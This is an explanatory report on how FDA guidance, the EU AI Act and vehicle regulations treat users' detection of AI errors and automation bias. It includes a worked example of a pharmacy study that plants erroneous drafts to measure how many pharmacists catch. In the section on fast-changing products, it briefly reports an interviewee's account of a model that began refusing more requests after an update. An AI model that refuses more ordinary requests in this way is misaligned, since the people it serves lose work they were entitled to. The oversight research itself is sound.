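A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect, that leads to a result the user did not expect, and that does or could cause harm. Results caused solely by device failure do not count. The definition arguably covers overreliance, because when software misses a bleed and a radiologist accepts its result, both the device and the user have contributed. The guidance also covers hazards in which a device failure and a user's mistake overlap. It lists failures to perceive, read, interpret,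 understand or act on information, which are close to the steps that Gaube and colleagues describe.

At the end of development, the manufacturer watches people use the finished device. The participants should resemble the real users, work in realistic conditions and perform every critical task, including rare ones if an error could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses and patients' relatives, and excludes the company's own staff in nearly all cases. Participants get the training that real users would get, then take a break of an hour or sometimes several days, because people forget what they learn. They should not think aloud as they work, because real users don't.

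Before the test, investigators define success for each task. During the test, they record errors and close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but recovers in time, and afterwards they interview participants. The interviews cannot replace observation, because people may not notice their own errors. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, users enter patients' weights in pounds without realising that the device accepts only kilograms. In another, a user ignores a genuine warning that the device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. The FDA first suggests reducing the false alarms, a remedy that would also apply to software that marks too much healthy tissue.

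The manufacturer's risk analysis determines whether test participants see a wrong AI output. If the analysis lists "notice that the software has missed a lesion" as a critical task, the test has to include missed lesions. A product could pass without participants seeing any errors if the only critical task listed is "open the scan and read the result".

The FDA replaced the 2016 edition in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updated the definitions, shortened the documentation section and deleted an outline for the final report, but did not change the approach to validation.

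### Why there is no numerical pass mark

The FDA describes this kind of test as mainly qualitative. Investigators record use errors to find out which part of the interface caused them. The FDA states that the purpose is not to measure error rates or compare them with a numerical limit. In one example, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and they say the options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error when the test is repeated.

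This approach can be stricter than a pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, a device would pass if 12 of 15 participants did a task correctly, even if the other three made a dangerous mistake that a clearer screen would prevent. The FDA would require the manufacturer to fix the screen, or to show that no practical change would reduce the risk further and that the benefits outweigh it. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version, and it accepts new instructions or training only if the manufacturer has tested that they work.

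The FDA also doubts that manufacturers could calculate the right sample size for a numerical test, because they don't know in advance how likely each problem is or how much users differ. Its minimum of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst sample found 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%.

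A simple calculation shows what 15 people can and cannot reveal. If each participant has the same chance p of making an error, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

In a test with 15 people, an error that 20% of users make has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but one that 5% of users make has only a 54% chance. Fifteen people are also too few to estimate a detection rate. If 12 of them catch a planted error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to 96%.

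The FDA's test suits an infusion pump better than a language model. A pump has a limited number of screens, and the manufacturer can fix the one that confuses people. A language model can produce wrong answers that nobody saw during development, so some errors will remain after any redesign. The test can show why a physician overlooked a wrong dose, but it doesn't measure how often physicians notice such errors, although the FDA also asks for reader studies of some imaging products.

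### When the FDA sees the results

A company that tests users does not always have to send the results to the FDA. In 2016 the agency proposed a list of device types that should always come with human factors data, but later replaced the list with an approach based on the risk of each product, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a meeting for manufacturers, explains the final version, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

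| Category | When it applies | What the company submits | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change does not affect how people use the device | A conclusion and a short summary | Software that detects lesions in the digestive tract gets a new algorithm but keeps its interface |
| 2 | The device or change affects no critical tasks, or there are good reasons not to submit a new test | The reasons | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir |
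| 3 | Critical tasks are affected and new test results are needed | A full report with those results | The same pump gets a touchscreen in place of a monochrome display |

The category 1 example is a problem for anyone who wants evidence about detection, because a new algorithm could change the detection rate even though the controls stay the same. It may miss different lesions from the old one, or make so few false marks that physicians stop looking carefully at the areas it leaves unmarked. The FDA's sample text covers the human factors evidence for this update in two paragraphs.

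The category determines only what the company sends to the FDA. Andrea Fiala, an engineer on the agency's human factors team, confirmed that it does not lower the standard for internal testing. Quality rules still require manufacturers to validate their designs, and inspectors can ask for the records. But if a company did not consider in its risk analysis that users might miss the new algorithm's errors, it may not have tested for that either.

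The boundary between the second and third categories is a matter of judgement. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that under a 2022 draft, any new or affected critical task led to a full report. The final version lets companies argue that an interface is simple, that similar ones have a good record, or that existing safeguards are adequate. Lenz, who advises manufacturers, expects the FDA's reviewers to ask for test results in some of these cases anyway. Anthony Maiorana of the FDA said that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface, which is one reason the agency has not defined the term.

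### AI-enabled devices and automation bias

The FDA does use numerical limits for AI performance. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft as of July 2026, recommends that manufacturers compare a preset limit with the end of the confidence interval, because the measured result alone does not account for chance. Suppose the criterion is a sensitivity of at least 80%, and the software finds 85 of 100 cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the software fails because the lower end is below 80%.

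The FDA draft refers manufacturers of devices with critical tasks to the human factors guidance. For other devices, it suggests evaluating whether users can consistently receive, understand, interpret and apply information, for instance when the manufacturer relies on that information to control a risk. It also warns that features meant to explain an AI system's output can seriously mislead people if nobody has tested them with the intended users. The experiment on aligned medical images supports that warning, since explanations raised trust but not accuracy.

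Automation bias plays a different part in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance does not describe how to test for the bias. It explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore outside the agency's review. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
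2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows how automation bias relates to the fourth condition. The FDA warns that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when people have no time to weigh other information, so software for urgent decisions remains a device. For example, a program that predicts long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt from review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not.

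*“Deregulation” on the Menu*, a law firm's article on JD Supra, says the 2026 revision removed automation bias and time pressure from the factors that decide whether software merely supports a professional. Both still appear in the 29 January version, but only under the fourth condition. The change matters most for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

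The fourth condition concerns whether a professional can check a recommendation, but the physicians at MedStar could check every draft and still missed most of the planted errors. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the condition. One product the FDA would not regulate turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. Its safety depends on that review, but the developer does not have to show the FDA how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch.

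### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, grades students, assesses people's creditworthiness or sorts emergency patients by urgency, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Four parts of the Act bear on whether people notice errors:

- Article 9 requires providers to manage risks and to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.
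- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions.
- Annex IV lists the technical documentation. It includes an assessment of the oversight measures, the metrics, and dated and signed test reports.

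A threshold under Article 9 is a release criterion in all but name, although the provider chooses both the metric and the number.

The Act prescribes a specific human check in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each independently caught 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84%, but they would catch fewer if both tended to miss the same close lookalikes.

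### Could a provider comply without measuring detection?

A hypothetical program ranks job applications and wrongly rejects 5% of suitable candidates. A recruiter is supposed to review its decisions. The provider tests the ranking against an accuracy threshold, adds an override button, and shows the reasons for each score. It also warns recruiters about automation bias, but never tests whether they notice a wrong rejection.

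On a narrow reading, this is enough. Article 14 covers what the design must enable people to do, not how often they must succeed. People can remain aware of a bias without resisting it, and a provider can point to the warning and the training material. Article 15 concerns the accuracy of the system, not of the recruiter. Article 9 does not mention a detection rate, so a provider may argue that ranking accuracy is a suitable metric. The legislators could also have required user studies if they had wanted them.

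The rules can be read more broadly, because Article 9 requires the tests to show that the system complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including effective oversight. Annex IV likewise covers metrics for compliance with requirements other than accuracy. An override button lets a recruiter reverse a rejection, but it doesn't ensure that she will recognise which rejections to reverse. A provider who has never watched a recruiter use the program has little evidence that oversight is effective.

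The text supports the broader reading insofar as that reading calls for some evidence about oversight, but it does not clearly require a detection rate. A provider might use interviews, expert reviews or a small test like the FDA's. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the case for measuring detection is much stronger if the provider relies on detection to meet that requirement. If the risk assessment claims that review reduces wrongful rejections from 5% to 1%, for example, it assumes that recruiters catch 80% of the errors, and without a test the provider has no basis for that figure. A provider that considered 5% acceptable without any review would not need the claim.

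The FDA's guidance shows a weakness in the narrow reading. It ranks safer design as the best way to reduce risk, followed by protective features such as alerts, and puts instructions and training last because people forget what they have read. A warning about automation bias belongs in the last group, so a provider that relied mainly on one would be using the kind of measure the FDA considers least effective.

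For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. National authorities can demand the documentation later, but no outside body has to approve it before launch. Some biometric systems need an independent assessment, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the assessment that already applies to the product. The provider will therefore often decide, based on its own reading of Article 14, whether anyone measures how well users detect errors.

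### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not yet apply. The original text set start dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved these to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

Delays to the technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures. They missed an initial deadline in April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. One of the planned standards covers human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, but only once the European Commission has listed the standard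 in the EU's Official Journal.

The oversight standard could settle much of the dispute over Article 14. If it requires a test with representative users and known errors, most providers will run one, because following a standard is easier than defending their own method. If it accepts a checklist of interface features, the narrow reading will probably prevail in practice, unless a court or authority rejects that reading.

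### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

A driver who supervises an assistance system may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a recruiter can reopen a rejected application the next day. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In its closing report of April 2024, NHTSA described a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half of them, for instance because it lacked data or another driver was at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

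| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers whose data NHTSA analysed did not brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard. Drivers in the third group had a different misunderstanding, apparently believing that the car was still steering.

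The crashes do not show how often drivers notice Autopilot's mistakes, because most drivers who noticed and corrected one do not appear in crash data. NHTSA still concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the many conditions in which drivers could use Autopilot. The system had measured attention mainly by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

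In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings, additional checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and a suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. It cited crashes in updated cars and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

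US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard required Tesla to show before the launch that drivers would stay engaged. The regulator acted only after there was evidence from crashes that some drivers did not.

### UN Regulation No. 171

European countries approve a type of car before companies can sell it. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets the conditions for systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it generally recognise one another's approvals.

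The regulation addresses two ways supervision can fail, one of which is driver disengagement. The system has to monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel when required and watching the road. If she looks away for more than a few seconds, it must warn her, then make the warnings more insistent, and finally stop the car if she doesn't respond. It also has to block further use by drivers who are repeatedly inattentive.

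The other is misunderstanding. The display must make clear whether the system is on and when the driver has to take over. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse and overreliance in its safety documents, and its manuals and advertising must not lead customers to overestimate what the system can do. A technical service, an organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority, audits the documents and tries the system on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report safety problems.

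These requirements address much of what NHTSA criticised in Autopilot, and they apply before the sale. But they measure attention, which is necessary for noticing an error but not sufficient. A driver can be watching the road and still realise too late that the car is not going to brake. To measure detection, investigators would have to make the system fail in a simulator or on a closed track and record the share of drivers who took over in time. The regulation sets no minimum for that share.

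The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways and let the system start some manoeuvres itself. These changes give drivers less to do and make monitoring their eyes more important.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law offers another route for systems that go beyond the regulation. A national authority can grant provisional approval if tests show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The approval is valid only in that country until the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU, although other countries may accept it earlier. In November 2025, Tesla said it was combining this route with Regulation No. 171 to seek approval from the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for a more capable system called FSD Supervised. Under such an exemption, the written limits do not cover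 everything the system does, so the evidence about drivers that an authority demands can matter more than those limits.

### Products that fall outside all three regimes

Most general-purpose chatbots and office assistants do not have to meet any of these requirements. An assistant that summarises contracts, drafts emails or fills in spreadsheets is not a medical device or a driver-assistance system, and usually has no use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as documenting them and, for the most capable ones, assessing large-scale risks. It also requires many chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine. None of these duties includes testing whether users notice wrong answers.

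Whether these rules apply depends more on a product's intended purpose than on its technology. If a company adapts a general assistant to rank job applicants, the use becomes high-risk under the EU rules, and the company may take on the provider's duties. Under the FDA guidance, software that gives patients recommendations about diagnosis or treatment counts as a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products, however. A chatbot offered for general questions can fall outside both sets of rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

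OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This statement helps define the product's intended purpose, but users like those in Bean's trial still have to recognise bad advice.

Consumer protection and liability law still apply to these products. A customer who loses money because a contract summary gave the wrong notice period may be able to sue, but the developer had no specific duty to find out beforehand how many customers would miss the mistake.

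## How to design and document a release check: a worked example

A hypothetical online pharmacy plans to release an assistant that drafts replies to customers' messages. A customer might ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, or why a parcel is late. A pharmacist reads each draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. All figures in this example, including the test results, are invented.

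### The claim, the errors and the limit

The team starts by writing down who will use the assistant and under what conditions: "Qualified pharmacists, after one hour of training, review drafts in the normal inbox while handling about 45 messages a day." The results will apply only to those people and conditions. The team then ranks the possible errors by severity.

| Severity | Examples | Role in the decision |
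|---|---|---|
| Serious | Wrong dose, missed drug interaction, no advice to seek urgent care, advice meant for someone else | Can block the launch |
| Moderate | Wrong refund or delivery date | Tracked |
| Minor | Clumsy wording | Tracked |

The limit for serious errors needs a justification. An audit has found serious errors in 0.6% of the replies that pharmacists write themselves, so the team decides that at most 0.6% of drafts may go out with a serious error uncorrected. In a benchmark run on 5,000 past messages, 150 drafts (3%) contain one. The share of these errors that pharmacists must catch is

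required detection rate = 1 − limit / error rate = 1 − 0.6 / 3 = 80%

The team fixes the limit, the scoring rules and the analysis before the first participant starts. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) shows one way to choose such a limit. It tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI tool at least as much as two additional mistakes would, using a margin of $0.05 based on pilot data and a judgement of what difference would matter in practice.

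### Choosing the planted errors

The team randomly picks 40 of the 150 faulty drafts, ten for each of the four kinds of serious error, which occurred about equally often in the benchmark. Random selection keeps anyone from filling the test with errors that are unusually easy or hard to spot. Two pharmacists who will not take part in the test independently confirm each error. They also check the drafts that are supposed to be correct.

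The team also prepares a corrected draft of each of the 40 messages. Some participants see the message with the error and others see the corrected draft. A confusing message can then affect both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a quiz experiment that also mixed a chatbot's false answers with correct ones and used signal detection theory to analyse the results.

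The team has to mask personal details in real messages, and the masking can damage the test. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, the software that masked names and dates in patients' messages sometimes masked the names of medicines too. A pharmacist can't recognise a wrong dose if she can't see which drug it is for, so someone has to reread every message after masking.

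The order of the drafts matters because catching one error can make people more careful. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI system once cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it" and led the participant to check more. The team therefore spreads the planted errors over several days, in a different random order for each pharmacist.

### Participants and working conditions

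The participants should be pharmacists who could later use the product. Research on reliance offers little guidance about them, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI system. Pharmacists who miss a drug interaction probably weren't looking for one, while students may never have learned about it.

Participants work on the finished review screen, connected to a copy of the pharmacy's records. Clinicians and others who tried the platform in *A Secure User Interface* asked for more patient information to help them assess the AI system's output. Participants in the pharmacy's test likewise need to see the customer's other prescriptions to catch a missed interaction.

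Each pharmacist handles the usual 45 messages a day, with the usual phone calls in between. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI system had produced its output. A test without deadlines would miss this. The pharmacy tells participants that drafts can contain mistakes, just as it will tell future users, and pays no bonus for finding them. It explains the planted errors after the test.

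A comparison group answers the same messages without AI drafts. It keeps the templates and reference books that pharmacists already use, because the pharmacy wants to compare the assistant with current practice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people experienced in running such comparisons for language models. They warned that members of a comparison group can easily open a public chatbot. Their remedies included restricted laptops and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used a chatbot, so that the investigators can exclude their data. Participants will know whether they have drafts, but the people who grade the replies need not know which group wrote them.

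### What to record

An error counts as detected only if the pharmacist removes it or discards the draft before sending the reply. A false alarm occurs when she changes a correct draft and makes its advice worse.

The team also records the time from opening the draft to the edit that removes the error. An average would be misleading because missed errors have no detection time. If pharmacists overlooked every difficult error, the average would cover only the easy ones and look excellent. It is better to report the share of all planted errors caught by a given time:

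| Time since the pharmacist opened the draft | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 45% |
| 60 seconds | 71% |
| 90 seconds | 84% |
| Any time before sending | 88% |

Based on these figures, if pharmacists had only 60 seconds per message on a busy day and worked no faster, they would catch 71% of the errors, and 0.87% of drafts would go out with a serious error. But they might speed up when rushed or skip the checks that take longest, so the pharmacy would have to test a 60-second limit before relying on this estimate.

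### How many pharmacists the study needs

The team first considers a study with 25 pharmacists who each see four planted errors. Suppose they catch 88 of the 100. This is above the required 80%, but the team follows the FDA's advice for AI-enabled devices and compares the requirement with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits proportions like this one:

lower end = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

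Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number shown, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the lower end of the interval is (0.88 + 0.019 − 0.067) / 1.038, or 80.2%, so the product passes by 0.2 percentage points.

That calculation treats the 100 results as independent, but four results from one person usually resemble one another. A careful pharmacist may catch all four errors while a hurried colleague misses three. The correlation within users measures this resemblance, from 0 when a person's results are unrelated to 1 when they are always the same. It reduces the amount of information in the sample:

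effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

In this formula, m is the number of planted errors per user and r is the correlation. If r is 0.2, the 100 results count as only 100 / 1.6 = 62.5 independent results. The lower end falls to 77.7%, and the product fails. It would still fail if r were 0.1, with a lower end of 78.9%.

Recruiting more people helps more than showing each person more errors. Forty pharmacists with four errors each give an effective sample of 100, so the product would narrowly pass with the same catch rate. Twenty-five pharmacists with eight errors each produce more results (200 compared with 160) but an effective sample of only 83. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of planted errors could raise the effective sample above five per person.

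The team chooses to test 70 pharmacists rather than 40 to reduce the risk of failing by chance. With 40 pharmacists, the product passes if they catch at least 141 of 160 errors. If pharmacists really catch 88% of errors, the result will fall below that mark by chance about half the time. With 70 pharmacists, the product needs 241 of 280, and it has about an 80% chance of passing at the same true rate. If the true rate were exactly 80%, it would pass only about 2.5% of the time.

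Nobody knows the correlation before the study, so the team agrees in advance to use 0.2 or the value estimated from the results, whichever is higher. Results for the same draft can also be correlated, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot. The team therefore shows each of the 40 errors to seven pharmacists, which covers far more errors than showing the same four to all 70. A mixed-effects model can account for differences between people and between drafts at once. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the writing experiment with exercises that made users stop and think, used such a model to check its main results.

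### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rate

The required detection rate of 80% assumes that exactly 3% of drafts contain a serious error. But 150 errors in 5,000 drafts are compatible with a true rate of 2.6% to 3.5%. At 3.5%, pharmacists would have to catch 83% of the serious errors. If the team had checked only 1,000 drafts and found 30 errors, the range would be 2.1% to 4.3%, and pharmacists would have to catch 86% at the upper end.

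The team can include both sources of uncertainty by calculating an upper limit for the undetected error rate itself. A common approximation is

upper limit = e × u × exp(1.96 × √[(1 − e)/(N × e) + (1 − u)/(k × u)])

where e is the error rate, N the number of drafts in the benchmark, u the share of errors that users miss and k the effective sample size of the user study. If pharmacists miss 12% of the errors, the best estimate is 0.36% in every case, but the upper limit depends on both samples:

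| | 1,000 drafts checked | 5,000 drafts checked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pharmacists | 0.68% | 0.63% |
| 70 pharmacists | 0.61% | 0.55% |

Only the largest combination stays below 0.6%. The study of 40 pharmacists that narrowly passed on detection alone would now fail, even with the larger benchmark. The team therefore makes this upper limit its blocking criterion. In the actual study, the 70 pharmacists catch 246 of 280 planted errors (87.9%), and the upper limit is 0.56%.

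The same correction has an even larger effect on false alarms. Each pharmacist sees 129 drafts without a planted error, for a total of 9,030. With a correlation of 0.2, these are equivalent to about 340 independent results. The pharmacists spoil 271 of the drafts, or 3.0%, and the upper end of the interval is 5.4%, which is within the team's limit of 10%.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

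The study could have been much shorter if a quarter or half of the drafts had contained errors, but the result would probably have been too favourable. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

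Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all examinations showed cancer. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

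The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists believed that real patients depended on their clinic readings. Rarity is usually thought to make people less willing to call an unclear case suspicious and quicker to stop looking. This should also reduce false alarms. The radiologists did raise fewer in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

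People can miss many rare errors even when they know how rare the errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. Before each block of images, the investigators told the students what share would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting makes detection worse when most of the voters are wrong. The pharmacy therefore could not count on a vote among several pharmacists to fix poor detection.

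In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, people did not miss more of the rarer abnormalities, possibly because the task was easy. All of these experiments used images, and people may read text differently.

A field experiment with written applications had a similar result, though it varied the AI system's quality and not just how often it made errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI system judged the applications less accurately and spent less time on them.

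### Setting the frequency of errors in the test

The safest approach is to plant errors as often as they occur in use. At a rate of 3%, a pharmacist must handle about 133 messages to see four errors, which takes three days at 45 messages a day. The pharmacy has time for this, so it does not need to correct its results for errors being rarer in use than in the test.

If the team could spare each pharmacist for only one day, it might plant four errors in 40 messages, a rate of 10%. It would then have to check whether the product would still pass if pharmacists missed more errors in normal use, where errors are rarer. In the image search experiment, the miss rate rose from 16% to 30% when the frequency of targets fell from 10% to 1%. If the pharmacists' miss rate rose by the same factor, from 12% to 22.5%, about 0.68% of drafts would go out with a serious error, which is above the limit. This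 calculation is a stress test, since the factor comes from a different task and a larger fall in frequency. For a proper correction, the team could assign some participants to each frequency and measure the difference in miss rates.

If a product made serious errors in 0.1% of drafts, the pharmacy would need 4,000 messages, or about 89 working days, to get four errors. It could instead add drafts with planted errors to live work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. It would invent the customers for these drafts so that no faulty reply could reach a real one.

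Practice before the test can also distort the result. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images received feedback on a third of the images. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the other images. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images and raised more false alarms. A practice session full of errors could therefore make pharmacists more alert than they will be at work. The pharmacy gives participants the same training it will give later users and no feedback during the test.

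Feedback might still help after release. Of seven countermeasures described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Planting errors alone is not a reliable remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

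### What the comparison group adds

Even frequent errors may not make people as careful as they are without automation. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more failures of an automated system when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually. To see whether the drafts make pharmacists worse, the pharmacy has 35 pharmacists answer the same 133 messages without drafts and checks how often they make the same mistakes on their own.

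| Replies with a serious error | With AI drafts | Without AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a planted error in the draft | 34 of 280 (12.1%) | 7 of 140 (5.0%) |
| All other messages | 9 of 9,030 (0.1%) | 23 of 4,515 (0.5%) |
| Total | 43 of 9,310 (0.46%) | 30 of 4,655 (0.64%) |

Pharmacists who receive a wrong draft send a serious error more than twice as often as colleagues who write their own replies, but a correct draft seems to protect them from mistakes of their own. Overall, the group with drafts does slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Looking only at the planted errors would have made the assistant seem clearly harmful, while looking only at the totals would have hidden how much a wrong draft misleads people.

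The totals are meaningful only because the test used the real error rate. If half the drafts had contained an error, the group with drafts would have done much worse overall, whatever the product's effect in normal use.

### Measures for longer conversations

Pharmacists can also chat with the assistant, for example to ask about a drug and then have it revise a draft. These conversations have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose several measures for such conversations.

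A turn-by-turn influence score tracks how far each of the assistant's replies shapes what the user does next. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong maximum dose for a child's medicine in its second reply and repeats it in the final draft. A pharmacy tests this conversation with 50 pharmacists. Twenty object immediately, ten object later in the conversation, five correct the final draft and 15 send the wrong dose. The detection rate is 70%, but only 40% of the pharmacists object before the error can affect the rest of the conversation.

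Another measure tracks how much of the assistant's advice the user adopts as the session goes on. If pharmacists check the first three answers against a reference book and then stop, an average for the session would hide the change. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions. For advice whose effects take time to appear, they recommend checking the outcome days or weeks later. The pharmacy could call customers after a week to ask what dose they took.

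Edit distance measures how much the user changes the AI system's text, but it is a poor measure of safety. Correcting a dose from "50 mg" to "5 mg" removes one character, while making a greeting friendlier may change twenty. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also measuring similarity of meaning and which parts of an answer people accept. For persuasive answers, they recommend planting errors and plotting how often users rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

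Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them. The pharmacy therefore bases its blocking criterion on the detection rate and tracks the other measures until it knows whether they predict missed errors.

### Products that change every few weeks

A developer could object that a study like this is out of date by the time it ends. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who know this problem well. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Another said that a study with people is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun" because every new model needs new participants. But only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, and most of their studies measured how much AI helps people, not whether people notice errors.

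The pharmacy's study needs 105 participants, close to the median of 110 for the studies discussed in the interviews, which ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. At 90 seconds a message, the 70 pharmacists with drafts spend about 233 hours in total. But recruiting participants and grading the replies may take weeks, so the pharmacy cannot repeat the study for every small update.

Interviewees recommended access to a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. If the supplier refuses, the pharmacy can run a short benchmark each morning to check whether the drafts have changed. It also decides in advance which later changes require a new user test:

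| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions to the model | Rerun the benchmark, and test users if serious errors become more common or a new kind appears |
| Serious errors become less than half as common | Test users at the new rate, because they may check less |
| New review screen | Test users |
| New group of users or new kind of message | Test those users or messages |
| Pharmacists spend 25% less time per draft than in the study | Plant errors in live work |
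| A year without a user test | Test users |

The percentages and dates are judgements, and a riskier product would need stricter ones. The time per draft is worth watching because users may check less carefully over time, even if the product stays the same. In *Looks Fine to Me*, repeated success made continued checking seem less worthwhile. One participant said they looked closely at an agent's work only when something had gone wrong.

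A repeat test can be smaller if the product has improved. Suppose an update reduces serious errors from 3% to 2%. Pharmacists now need to catch only 70% of them (1 − 0.6 / 2). If they still catch 88%, a test with 17 pharmacists and four errors each has about an 80% chance of showing that they catch more than 70%. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 2% estimate, so a careful team would recruit a few more pharmacists.

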